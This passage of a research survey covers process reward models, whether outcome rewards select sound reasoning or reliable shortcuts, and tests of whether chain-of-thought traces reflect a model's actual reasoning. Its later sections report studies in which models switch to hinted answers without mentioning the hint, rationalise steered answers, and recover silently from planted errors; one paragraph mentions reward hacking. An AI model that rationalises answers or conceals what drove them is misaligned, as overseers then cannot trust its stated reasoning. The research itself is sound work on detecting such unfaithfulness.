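Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, explicitly define a step's quality as the probability of success from that point. Their PRM predicts that probability and a measure of its own confidence. If three of eight attempts from a step succeed, they train the PRM to assign a high probability to a count of three, rather than to output exactly 3/8. This improved its choice among 16 solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the underlying model, but it located errors only about as well as an ordinary PRM. One would expect both results from a better estimate of V.

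An earlier paper from the same group, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), examined 3.2 million steps with 16 continuations each. It argues that most steps with only a few successes are wrong steps that the completer happened to repair, so their hard labels are in effect flipped. Training on 10% of the solutions, selected because they mixed right and wrong steps and had few of these doubtful labels, worked as well as training on all of them.

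Zhang and colleagues varied the share of successes required for a step to count as correct, testing every threshold from one-eighth to seven-eighths. Results got worse as the threshold rose. A higher threshold rejects more mistaken steps that are later repaired, but it also marks more correct steps on hard problems as wrong. Leaving out doubtful solutions avoids this trade-off.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, adjust for the completer's ability. They compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that completers placed the first mistake too early mainly on problems they seldom solved. Strong completers placed it too late mainly on problems they usually solved, because they repaired the mistake and failed only after further ones. Ding and colleagues therefore divide the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem:

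adjusted label = min(soft label / success rate from the start, 1)

A soft label of 0.375 becomes 0.5 when the completer solves the problem 75% of the time, and 1 when that rate is 30%. The method applies this adjustment near the first suspected mistake and uses hard labels elsewhere. Together with careful problem selection, it raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1 without an outside judge.

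That is a large gain, but the method doesn't run rollouts on solutions with correct answers. It takes these solutions from problems the completer usually solves and labels every step correct, so the labels again depend only on the final answer. It does this on the grounds that few of these solutions contain mistakes and checking them would take too much computation.

Xie and colleagues use a judge only to discount successful continuations in which a later step openly corrects the step being labelled. In the cookie example, this would remove all three rescues and give "86 cookies" the label 0. With this change, the ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3. They then trained the PRM repeatedly, each time replacing labels that differed greatly from its scores with those scores, and reached 57.4. However, the judge would leave the label for "4 + 2 = 6" unchanged, because the solution reaches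 the right answer without correcting anything.

These methods remove more than sampling error, because they can also compensate for a completer that is weak or one that repairs mistakes. But if a wrong step leads to the right answer without being repaired, only a checker that reads the step can detect the error, such as the judge that Zhang and colleagues used for agreement filtering.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, provide an unusually direct way to see how much the answer itself is to blame. Their PRM learns without rollouts, from one label per solution. It predicts for each step t the probability p_t that the solution contains a mistake by then, and combines the predictions into one:

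p = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ exp(p_j/α)

The most suspicious steps get the most weight, and a smaller α increases their share. With predictions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the combined figure is 0.52 for α = 1 and 0.87 for α = 0.2, whereas a plain average would give 0.37. Training compares the combined figure with whether the final answer is wrong. Taking the highest p_t instead didn't work, because the PRM learned to make useful predictions only at the last step.

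With final answers as labels, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. On the same solutions, Math-Shepherd's labels gave 27.8, the implicit method 32.5, and Ding and colleagues' method 29.1. Ding and colleagues got 59.1 with their method on data they had selected themselves.

Jia and colleagues then replaced the final answers with one label per solution, derived from PRM800K, that indicates whether a human marked any step as wrong. With a suitable α, the PRM performed nearly as well as one trained on every human step label. This experiment used a different model and different solutions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but it suggests that finding the wrong step is easier than knowing whether a solution contains one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer.

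| PRM | Basis of the step labels | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Final answers only | 40.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | Rollouts, minus open corrections | 57.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Rollouts, adjusted for the completer | 59.1 |
| She and colleagues | Human labels with written analyses | 70.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Rollouts confirmed by a judge | 73.5 |
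| Zhang and colleagues, 72 billion parameters | Rollouts confirmed by a judge | 78.3 |

The PRMs were trained on different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the three highest-scoring PRMs all used labels that involved a person or a model reading the steps. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when simply prompted to find the mistakes.

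### When later success is the right thing to measure

V's weakness as a measure of correctness doesn't matter if a developer wants V itself. A search program that builds a solution step by step needs a good estimate of V to decide which partial solution to extend. The proof about four points on a circle is useless to a model that can't continue from it, and "86 cookies" does little harm to a model that will correct it later.

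The results from Wang, Li and colleagues partly support this. When their PRM chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it picked the right answer to 44.5% of competition problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. As a reward in reinforcement learning, the PRM raised a Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while an ORM raised it to 81.8%.

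But PRMs trained to judge steps have done at least as well in search itself. She and colleagues had a Qwen model propose eight candidates for each next step and let a PRM choose one. Without a PRM, the model averaged 41.0% over six sets of problems. Math-Shepherd's PRM raised the average to 42.8%, the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K to 43.8%, Zhang and colleagues' smaller PRM to 46.8%, and She and colleagues' own to 49.4%. The PRMs differ in their underlying models as well as their labels, and one test set has only 30 problems. Math-Shepherd's labels also estimate how often its own completer would succeed, while the search depends on how often the Qwen model would.

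The same mismatch can develop during training. After reinforcement learning had improved the Mistral model, Math-Shepherd's PRM picked the right answer to 41.1% of competition problems, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote. Wang, Li and colleagues thought the original PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger model. One response is to update the PRM constantly, as PRIME does.

The argument for using success probability, V, for credit assignment is stronger if the reward is the change in V across a step instead of V itself. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a version by Setlur and colleagues that adds a term to the usual rollout reward for how much the step improves a second model's chances of success. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes another that scores each token by the difference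 in average reward between solutions with and without it, using only right-or-wrong outcomes. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that such rewards are less open to reward hacking because they come straight from sampled outcomes, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

Scoring a step by the change in the chance of success corrects some of the unfairness in the earlier examples. If the completer has no chance of solving the geometry problem before or after the step about the circle, the step scores 0 and isn't penalized for the problem's difficulty. If the chance of solving the cookie problem falls from 0.9 to 0.375 after "8 dozen is 86 cookies", the step scores −0.525, which is a reasonable penalty even though three continuations still reached the correct answer.

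Scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of a correct answer still rewards a wrong step that leads to the correct answer. If a model solves the cookie problem half the time and then writes "4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies", its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.5 to nearly 1. The step scores almost +0.5, which is close to the highest score any step could get from the same starting point.

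## When correct answers are enough to select correct steps

"4 + 2 = 6" gives the right answer to the problem about Beth's cookies, but the same method fails on most other problems. The best argument for outcome supervision is that, over thousands of problems and many rounds of training, a model should drop methods that work only by luck and keep those that work reliably, as sound reasoning usually does. This argument holds up well for lucky guesses but fails for shortcuts that are about as reliable as sound reasoning.

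### Selecting more than once

One pass of an outcome filter multiplies the odds of sound to unsound traces by a/g, where a and g are the chances that a sound and an unsound trace reach the right answer. If the model then learns to write traces in the same proportions as those the filter kept, the next pass multiplies the odds by a/g again. After k rounds:

sound : unsound = (sound : unsound at the start) × (a/g)^k

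Suppose 2% of a model's traces on a hard problem are sound, and sound traces succeed 95% of the time. The table shows the share of sound traces after each round.

| How often unsound traces succeed (g) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 95% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% | 2% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

When unsound traces reach the correct answer only by lucky guesses, most of the traces kept after one round are still unsound, but almost all of those kept after a second round are sound. If the unsound traces instead use a shortcut that works 95% of the time, no number of rounds makes any difference.

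A real model probably produces both guesses and shortcuts. Suppose that at the start, 2% of its traces are sound, 5% use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time, and 93% are guesses that succeed 5% of the time.

| | Sound | Shortcut | Guess | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Round 1 | 17% | 42% | 41% | 58% |
| Round 2 | 28% | 69% | 4% | 92% |
| Round 3 | 29% | 71% | under 1% | 95% |

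Training has replaced the guesses with sound traces and shortcuts in their original ratio of two to five, and more rounds won't change that ratio. A developer who watched only accuracy would think that training had gone very well.

This calculation leaves out some things that matter in practice. A developer who samples 16 traces for the problem has a 72% chance of getting no sound ones. But a model learns from many problems at once, so training may not favor a shortcut that works on this problem if it fails on others. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model seems to have learned this way.

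### A theorem about correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the same argument for reinforcement learning. They use the advantage from DeepSeek's training method, which compares each output's reward with its group's average. If π is the share of sound traces, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the group is large, then:

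average advantage of a sound trace = (1 − π)(a − g) / σ

average advantage of an unsound trace = −π(a − g) / σ

If a is larger than g, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound traces more likely on average. In the hard problem with lucky guesses, a sound trace gets about +3.5 on average and an unsound one about −0.07. This difference holds only on average, because every trace that reaches the right answer gets the same +3.7, sound or not.

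The theorem assumes that a is larger than g, which is most of what we would want it to prove. Wen and colleagues justify this by arguing that pretraining gives models strong logical habits, so correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to lead to correct answers. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, in which case training could reinforce a bias that happens to give right answers.

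They also expect the gap between a and g to widen during training, as sound traces become more reliable and spurious ones less so. The mixed example shows how it can narrow instead. At the start, unsound traces succeed only about 10% of the time because most of them are guesses. After two rounds, most of the remaining unsound traces use the shortcut, and they succeed 91% of the time. The theorem's assumption still holds, but the gap left for training to act on is small.

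The proof also applies to properties other than logical correctness. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why models' traces grow longer during training, by replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short". Training reinforces any property that makes a right answer more likely, whether soundness, length or a good shortcut.

### Counting only sound successes

Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Researchers often measure Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found that trained models beat their base models at small K, but the base models overtook them as K grew. They concluded that training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

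Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes were lucky, so they proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right, one of them by sound reasoning. If someone picks four of the 16 at random, then:

Pass@4 = 1 − (ways to pick 4 from the 12 wrong attempts) / (ways to pick 4 from 16) = 1 − 495/1,820 ≈ 73%

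CoT-Pass@4 = 1 − (ways to pick 4 from the other 15) / (ways to pick 4 from 16) = 1 − 1,365/1,820 = 25%

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, for K up to 1,024. On Pass@K, the base model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and on Minerva, which includes many physics questions, training did not improve the results.

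Wen and colleagues had too many traces to read by hand, so they used an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge them. The model checked each trace several times, and they reported results under three rules for accepting a trace: at least one check passes it, most do, or all do. They also checked some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Repeated checks reduce random errors, but they can't remove a bias that affects every check. For example, Wen and colleagues defined correct reasoning as accurate and complete, so the judge could underrate a base model that skips obvious steps if it tended to reject terse traces. It might also miss a well-written shortcut, which is the kind of flaw that outcome supervision is most likely to leave uncorrected.

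Wen and colleagues then repeated the training and tracked both measures. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start, as the theorem predicts. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, answers also improved faster than reasoning. One would expect this if training removes guesses quickly and dependable shortcuts slowly or not at all.

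The result was less encouraging for a much smaller model. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with several kinds of reward and rated the logical validity of the model's traces on 45 questions.

| Reward | Accuracy on the full test | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
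| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Training on final answers raised accuracy while the share of valid traces fell. With so few questions, the fall amounts to about seven traces and may be due to chance. The share was even lower with step rewards, which is a warning about how developers define them. Palandye and colleagues rewarded a step if its calculation matched one in the reference solution, so the model could earn the reward for a self-contradictory argument if the numbers matched.

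### Can training on answers repair bad reasoning?

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, deliberately taught a model bad reasoning and then trained it on final answers. They used OLMo-2-1B, which has one billion parameters, and the human-written solutions in GSM8K. A program inserted one of six kinds of error into a solution, such as multiplying instead of dividing or leaving out a step, and recalculated everything after it. They varied the kind of error, its position and the share of corrupted solutions, and fine-tuned a separate model on each of 361 versions of the data.

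A model fine-tuned on uncorrupted solutions got 43.6% of test problems right in at least one of two attempts. When all the solutions were corrupted, the average was 13.8%. Reinforcement learning on the original problems then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst version ended 1.8 points below the model that had started from correct solutions.

The models hardly needed correct solutions for fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight three-line examples of false arithmetic, such as "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26". After reinforcement learning, it reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the model fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% for one that had no fine-tuning. Their explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Part of the gain seems to come from format,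 since the grading program accepted only answers in an exact layout, and the model without fine-tuning formatted its traces badly. With 32 attempts per problem, that model reached 80.1%, and the others were less than ten points ahead.

This is good evidence that a bad start doesn't have to limit a model's final accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the model unlearned bad reasoning, because the researchers scored only the answers after training. They also took the six kinds of error from traces that ended in wrong answers. An outcome reward can catch such errors easily, since g is close to zero for them. Errors are harder to catch when a wrong trace leads to a right answer. In a third of the corrupted versions, the researchers put the correct answer after a wrong trace. Accuracy recovered there too, but because the researchers didn't check the steps, we can't tell whether those models corrected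 their reasoning or learned to disregard it.

### Why easy problems help

In some tasks, training on answers provably leads to a sound method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle with two separate chains of points joined by arrows. The model receives the arrows in any order and a starting point, and has to name the last point in the starting point's chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model of fixed size can't do this for long chains without writing intermediate steps. The obvious method is to follow the arrows one at a time.

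A model could also earn the reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it happened to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training on final answers still leads a simple one-layer model to follow the arrows, and that it then solves longer chains than those it trained on. The proof requires that the model start with a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards, and that the training data include enough puzzles that start near the end of a chain.

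Without those easy puzzles, training time would grow exponentially with the length of the chain. An untrained model that starts far from the end is almost certain to jump somewhere else along the way, and is then equally likely to finish at either end. A good first step therefore barely affects the reward, so in effect a and g are both close to one half. Near the end of a chain, a forward step often leads straight to the right answer, and the model can learn from the difference in reward.

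The researchers found the same effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which each variable depends on others. They tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better when trained without any problems at the test level than when trained only on those problems, although training on only the easiest problems also failed. On a version of the task with a single chain of variables, a language model examined 100 of the trained model's correct solutions and found that 98 traced the chain back from the target and then calculated forwards. This is about the best result we could hope for from answers alone, but the researchers generated the problems, and few other methods work well on this task.

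### Are step labels statistically necessary?

Learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs, whatever algorithm it uses. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step labels don't greatly reduce that number under certain conditions. Their learner has a fixed collection of attempts, each with only a total score, which is the sum of hidden scores for the steps. It looks for step scores that add up to the right totals, then uses them as the labels for any method that works with step labels.

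Restaurant bills are a good comparison. Someone who sees many bills that show what each table ordered and the total, but not the individual prices, can usually work out the price of each dish. If every table that orders soup also orders bread, the two prices can't be separated, but this matters only when someone orders soup alone.

The theorem limits how wrong the learner can be about the average total score of a new way of behaving:

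error ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(N/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts in the collection, N the number of scoring rules under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new behaviour takes any given step in any given situation than the old attempts did. The symbol ≲ leaves out constant factors. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

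Language models fit these conditions poorly. The result is useful when many attempts pass through the same situations, as when a robot reaches the same position by different routes. For a model that writes text, the situation is everything it has written so far, so two long traces rarely share one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole traces. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of the 20 choices in a trace, it is about a million times as likely to write that trace.

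A more basic problem is that the theorem requires the total score to be the sum of the step scores. If steps are scored by whether they are correct, "4 + 2 = 6" breaks this condition, because a solution with no correct steps gets full marks. A developer could satisfy the condition by giving the whole score to the last step, but then the theorem is only about getting right answers. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the total, because errors in the step scores can cancel out. So the theorem gives reason to doubt that step labels are needed for accuracy, but it doesn't show that a model trained without them will reason soundly.

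The same paper shows that rewarding each step by the change in the chance of success leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome, whichever model writes the rollouts. Rewarding each step by the chance of success itself can lead to behaviour that scores at least a third lower on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports using changes for credit assignment, though "best" here again means best at reaching right answers.

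Two later results show that step labels can still save a lot of data. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, the saving grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is now the number of reasoning steps. For 20 steps, the factor is about 6.7, ignoring constants. This result is compatible with the earlier theorem, which ignores factors of that size.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that choose their own attempts. They found a method that learns efficiently from outcomes alone, again given good coverage. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows with d² for a learner with step rewards and exponentially with d for a learner with only outcomes, where d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward. Outcomes alone are therefore not always enough for efficient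 learning, even on short tasks.

Related theoretical work examines what a learner gains from seeing the steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learners that see only questions and answers with learners that also see the correct reasoning. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies how many examples a learner needs when it sees the correct reasoning. A model trained by reinforcement learning differs from both kinds of learner because it sees its own steps but isn't told which are correct.

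### Answers that fit more than one method

All these results concern how much data a learner needs, but more data of the same kind doesn't help when two methods give the same answer to every training problem. Researchers have analysed this problem most fully for neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts in an input and a fixed rule computes the answer from them. The developer usually supplies only the answers, so the network has to learn the concepts without labels.

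Suppose such a system adds two handwritten digits, using one network to read both, and the only training sum is 0 + 1 = 1. The network may learn to read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. Including 0 + 0 = 0 in the training data rules this out.

| How the network reads "0" and "1" | Answer to 0 + 1 | Answer to 0 + 0 |
|---|---|---|
| As 0 and 1 | 1, correct | 0, correct |
| As 1 and 0 | 1, correct | 2, wrong |

Even a million more pictures of 0 + 1 would not have ruled out the swapped reading. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut, a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible but gets the concepts wrong. In simple cases, a developer can count the possible solutions by trying every reading of the concepts and keeping those that give the right answer to every training example. Any solution other than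 the intended one is a shortcut. The first sum alone allows two solutions, and both sums together allow only one.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the problem, which are ways of exchanging concepts that still satisfy every training constraint. Training on every possible input doesn't always remove them. For example, a system might have to say whether an odd number of three switches are on. The switches have eight settings, and each answer fits four of them. A network that reads all three switches together can therefore mistake each setting for any of the four with the same answer and still be correct, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 solutions, only one of them intended.

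Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of system on digit addition with every pair of digits in the training data. Among runs that learned to add almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the systems read each digit separately, none did. But reading digits separately no longer prevented shortcuts when the training data included only 16 of the 100 pairs and always paired even digits with even and odd with odd. The systems then scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums and below 1 on the digits.

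Supplying labels for some of the digits helped, though how much depended on the system and on what the researchers combined the labels with. In a smaller experiment, giving the systems a second task worked very well, because a wrong reading of the digits seldom gives both the right sum and the right product. One system scored 0 on recognising digits after learning only to add, 38 after learning only to multiply, and 99.8 after learning both.

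A shortcut may do no harm until someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it classifies pedestrians as red lights, it still stops correctly. But if the same network drives an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, it will not stop for pedestrians either. On real driving scenes, one system scored 71 on choosing the right action but only 39 on recognising the concepts behind it. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to about 60 and lowered the action score to 68.

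### Testing programs in invented worlds

Researchers encountered the same problem earlier in systems that answer questions about tables. These systems translate a question into a small program, run it on the table and compare the result with the known answer. Suppose the question is how many races a runner won, and the answer is 3. A program that counts her first places gives 3, but so might one that counts the races she ran in May. The second program is called spurious because it gives the right answer without representing what the question means.

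Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, found a way to expose spurious programs. They made up new tables, had crowdworkers answer the questions using these tables, and rejected any program that gave a different answer. This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. The workers supplied only answers, without reading or writing any programs, but they did so for tables on which right and wrong programs would disagree.

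The method also works on the problem about Beth's cookies. With four batches of two dozen and 16 people, the right answer is 96/16 = 6, and the shortcut of adding 4 + 2 also gives 6. With 12 people, the right answer is 8, but the shortcut still gives 6. A developer who has a correct formula for a problem can produce as many variants as needed and calculate their answers automatically.

Reasoning traces are harder to test than programs because a developer can't simply run a trace on new numbers. The developer can give the model the altered problem, but the model may write a different trace, so the test measures the model's reliability, not whether the original trace was sound. Testing on invented cases also reveals only the shortcuts that fail on those cases. Even a model that solves every variant may not be using the reasoning it writes, a problem that reinforcement learning on answers has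 made more common on some tasks.

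## Tests for whether a model reasons or rationalises

Giving a model new numbers can show whether its method works, but not whether it uses the trace it writes. Researchers test that by altering the trace or looking inside the model, much as others covered a bird's wing to see whether the "black wing" score changed. Most tests check whether the answer depends on the trace, some check whether the model worked forward from the question, and hardly any check whether the steps are sound.

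### Cutting the trace short

For the most widely used test, Lanham and colleagues collected traces from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut each trace after its first sentence, after its second and so on, and made the model answer immediately from what was left. They counted how often this answer differed from the one the model gave after the full trace. If the answer never changes after the first sentence, the later sentences probably had no effect on it.

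The table shows four of the eight tests. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Test | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Cutting the trace | Adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
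| LogiQA, logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU, many subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC (Easy), school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The LogiQA result shows that a model's answers can depend on its traces even when the traces barely improve accuracy. This dependence was stronger on LogiQA than on any other test except AQuA, yet the traces raised accuracy by only about one point.

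Forcing a model to answer early can also produce an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) kept the first 10% of each of Qwen3-32B's traces on competition mathematics problems. When they forced an answer at that point, it was right for 34% of the problems. When they let the model continue freely from the same point, eight times per problem, at least six of the eight continuations were right for 70% of the problems. One problem was to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

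A changed answer after a cut may be a side effect of the interruption. Wang and Zhu conclude more boldly that models have the answer before they can state it. They estimate that 52–88% of the tokens in a trace come after the answer is recoverable. But a free continuation contains more reasoning, so "recoverable" here means only that the model will probably reach the answer. The share of continuations that end correctly is the same quantity as a soft rollout label, and a good model scores highly on it from the first word. The model here solved 82% of the problems from scratch. The result therefore doesn't show that most of the trace was unnecessary, and Wang and Zhu say their measure captures behaviour, not internal states.

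### Adding a mistake

Lanham and colleagues' other main test changes a step instead of removing it. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence so that 24% became 20%, then let the first model continue from there. It got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

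A changed answer like this is good evidence that the model used the altered line. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that ignored the trace gets the same score as one that read it closely enough to catch the mistake.

Recent reasoning models often catch mistakes inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They added false steps, invented facts, random characters and text from Wikipedia, and had each model continue eight times. The models nearly always recovered, and larger models did so more often. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" were central to these recoveries. Rewording a trace without changing its content lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed such expressions.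 A changed answer can therefore result from a change in style as well as content.

Some models recover from errors in their reasoning without visibly correcting them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into traces for GSM8K problems. In 55–78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models ended the trace with a wrong result but gave the right final answer. In one case, the trace ended with $20 and the model then answered $18. The models openly corrected the error in under 6% of cases. They still recovered silently when the researchers hid the question, so they could do it from the trace alone. An answer can therefore contradict the trace's conclusion and still depend on other lines in the trace.

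Without planted errors, the same models gave a right answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of cases. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it can't solve, while researchers plant errors in traces for problems it can. Tests with planted errors may therefore understate how much the answer normally depends on the trace.

Removing a trace and corrupting it can also give conflicting results. When Cox and colleagues replaced traces with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a trace that argued for the wrong answer, more than half of every model's answers changed on one task, spotting anachronisms. Traces improved accuracy least overall on that task, so a misleading trace could change the models' answers even to questions they didn't need a trace to answer.

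### Planting a hint

In another test, a researcher records a model's answer, then asks the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. If the trace argues for A on other grounds, the model seems to have reasoned backward from the hinted answer.

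Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small models with three kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the trace failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to the traces that omitted the hint. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. So a trace that omits the hint can still influence the answer. It may still be a rationalisation, though, since a model can write an argument for the hinted option and then rely on it.

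They also argue that many omissions are due to brevity, because a model that writes several traces will often mention the hint in one of them. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But a 13% chance per trace would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user normally sees only one trace. For hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, extra attempts made little difference.

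The result also depends on which grader decides whether a trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares two automatic graders on the same traces. Overall, one classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, and the other classified 82.6% that way. For hints that relied on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the grader.

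### Reading the answer from activations

Researchers can also look for an answer before the model writes anything. As a language model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts something from them. Cox and colleagues made the predictions mentioned earlier with a very simple probe at the last token before the trace:

w = (average activations before a "yes" answer) − (average activations before a "no" answer)

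The probe scored each new question by how closely the model's activations on it pointed in the direction w. The probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For every model, the AUC was above 0.98 on anachronisms and on the acceptability of social behaviour. On logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

A good prediction doesn't prove that the model has decided, because the probe could be detecting something that only correlates with the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of the direction w to the activations while the model wrote its trace, to push it towards the wrong answer. This flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer about a sports sentence. In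 others, it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

These traces look like rationalisations, but the push could also have changed what the model represents about Messi. In that case, the model reasoned forward from a false premise. The conclusions that didn't follow from true facts are harder to explain this way.

Reasoning models show the same pattern when they decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict this choice before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering the model's activations changed its behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning trace often justified the new choice.

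Models don't always decide early. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that could act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the trace, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, hardly better than a classifier that saw only the text. The probe's AUC reached 0.976 only at the end. *Why2Speak* warns that a probe applied this late may be detecting information copied from the explanation the model has just written.

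A probe that seems to find the model's answer in the middle of a trace may also be detecting only what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes of the same kind on the moment just before a model names one of the wrong candidates. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted its final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B on an artificial reasoning task, the first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, when guessing would give 18.6%.

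Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested a different model on general-knowledge questions. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the task, the model and the type of probe together, so they can't say which change made the difference. Mistaking the next candidate for the final answer is probably less of a problem for probes that run before the trace begins, because the next word is seldom an answer at that point.

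### When the question is easy

Question difficulty is the main confound in tests of whether a model's answer depends on its trace. A model may already have the answer before its trace begins because the question is easy for it. A low score shows that the model didn't need its trace for those questions, but not that training taught it to rationalise.

Lanham and colleagues tested models on addition, where they could control the difficulty. The models added between 2 and 16 numbers, with and without writing out the working. The two answers matched more often when there were fewer numbers to add and when the model was larger.

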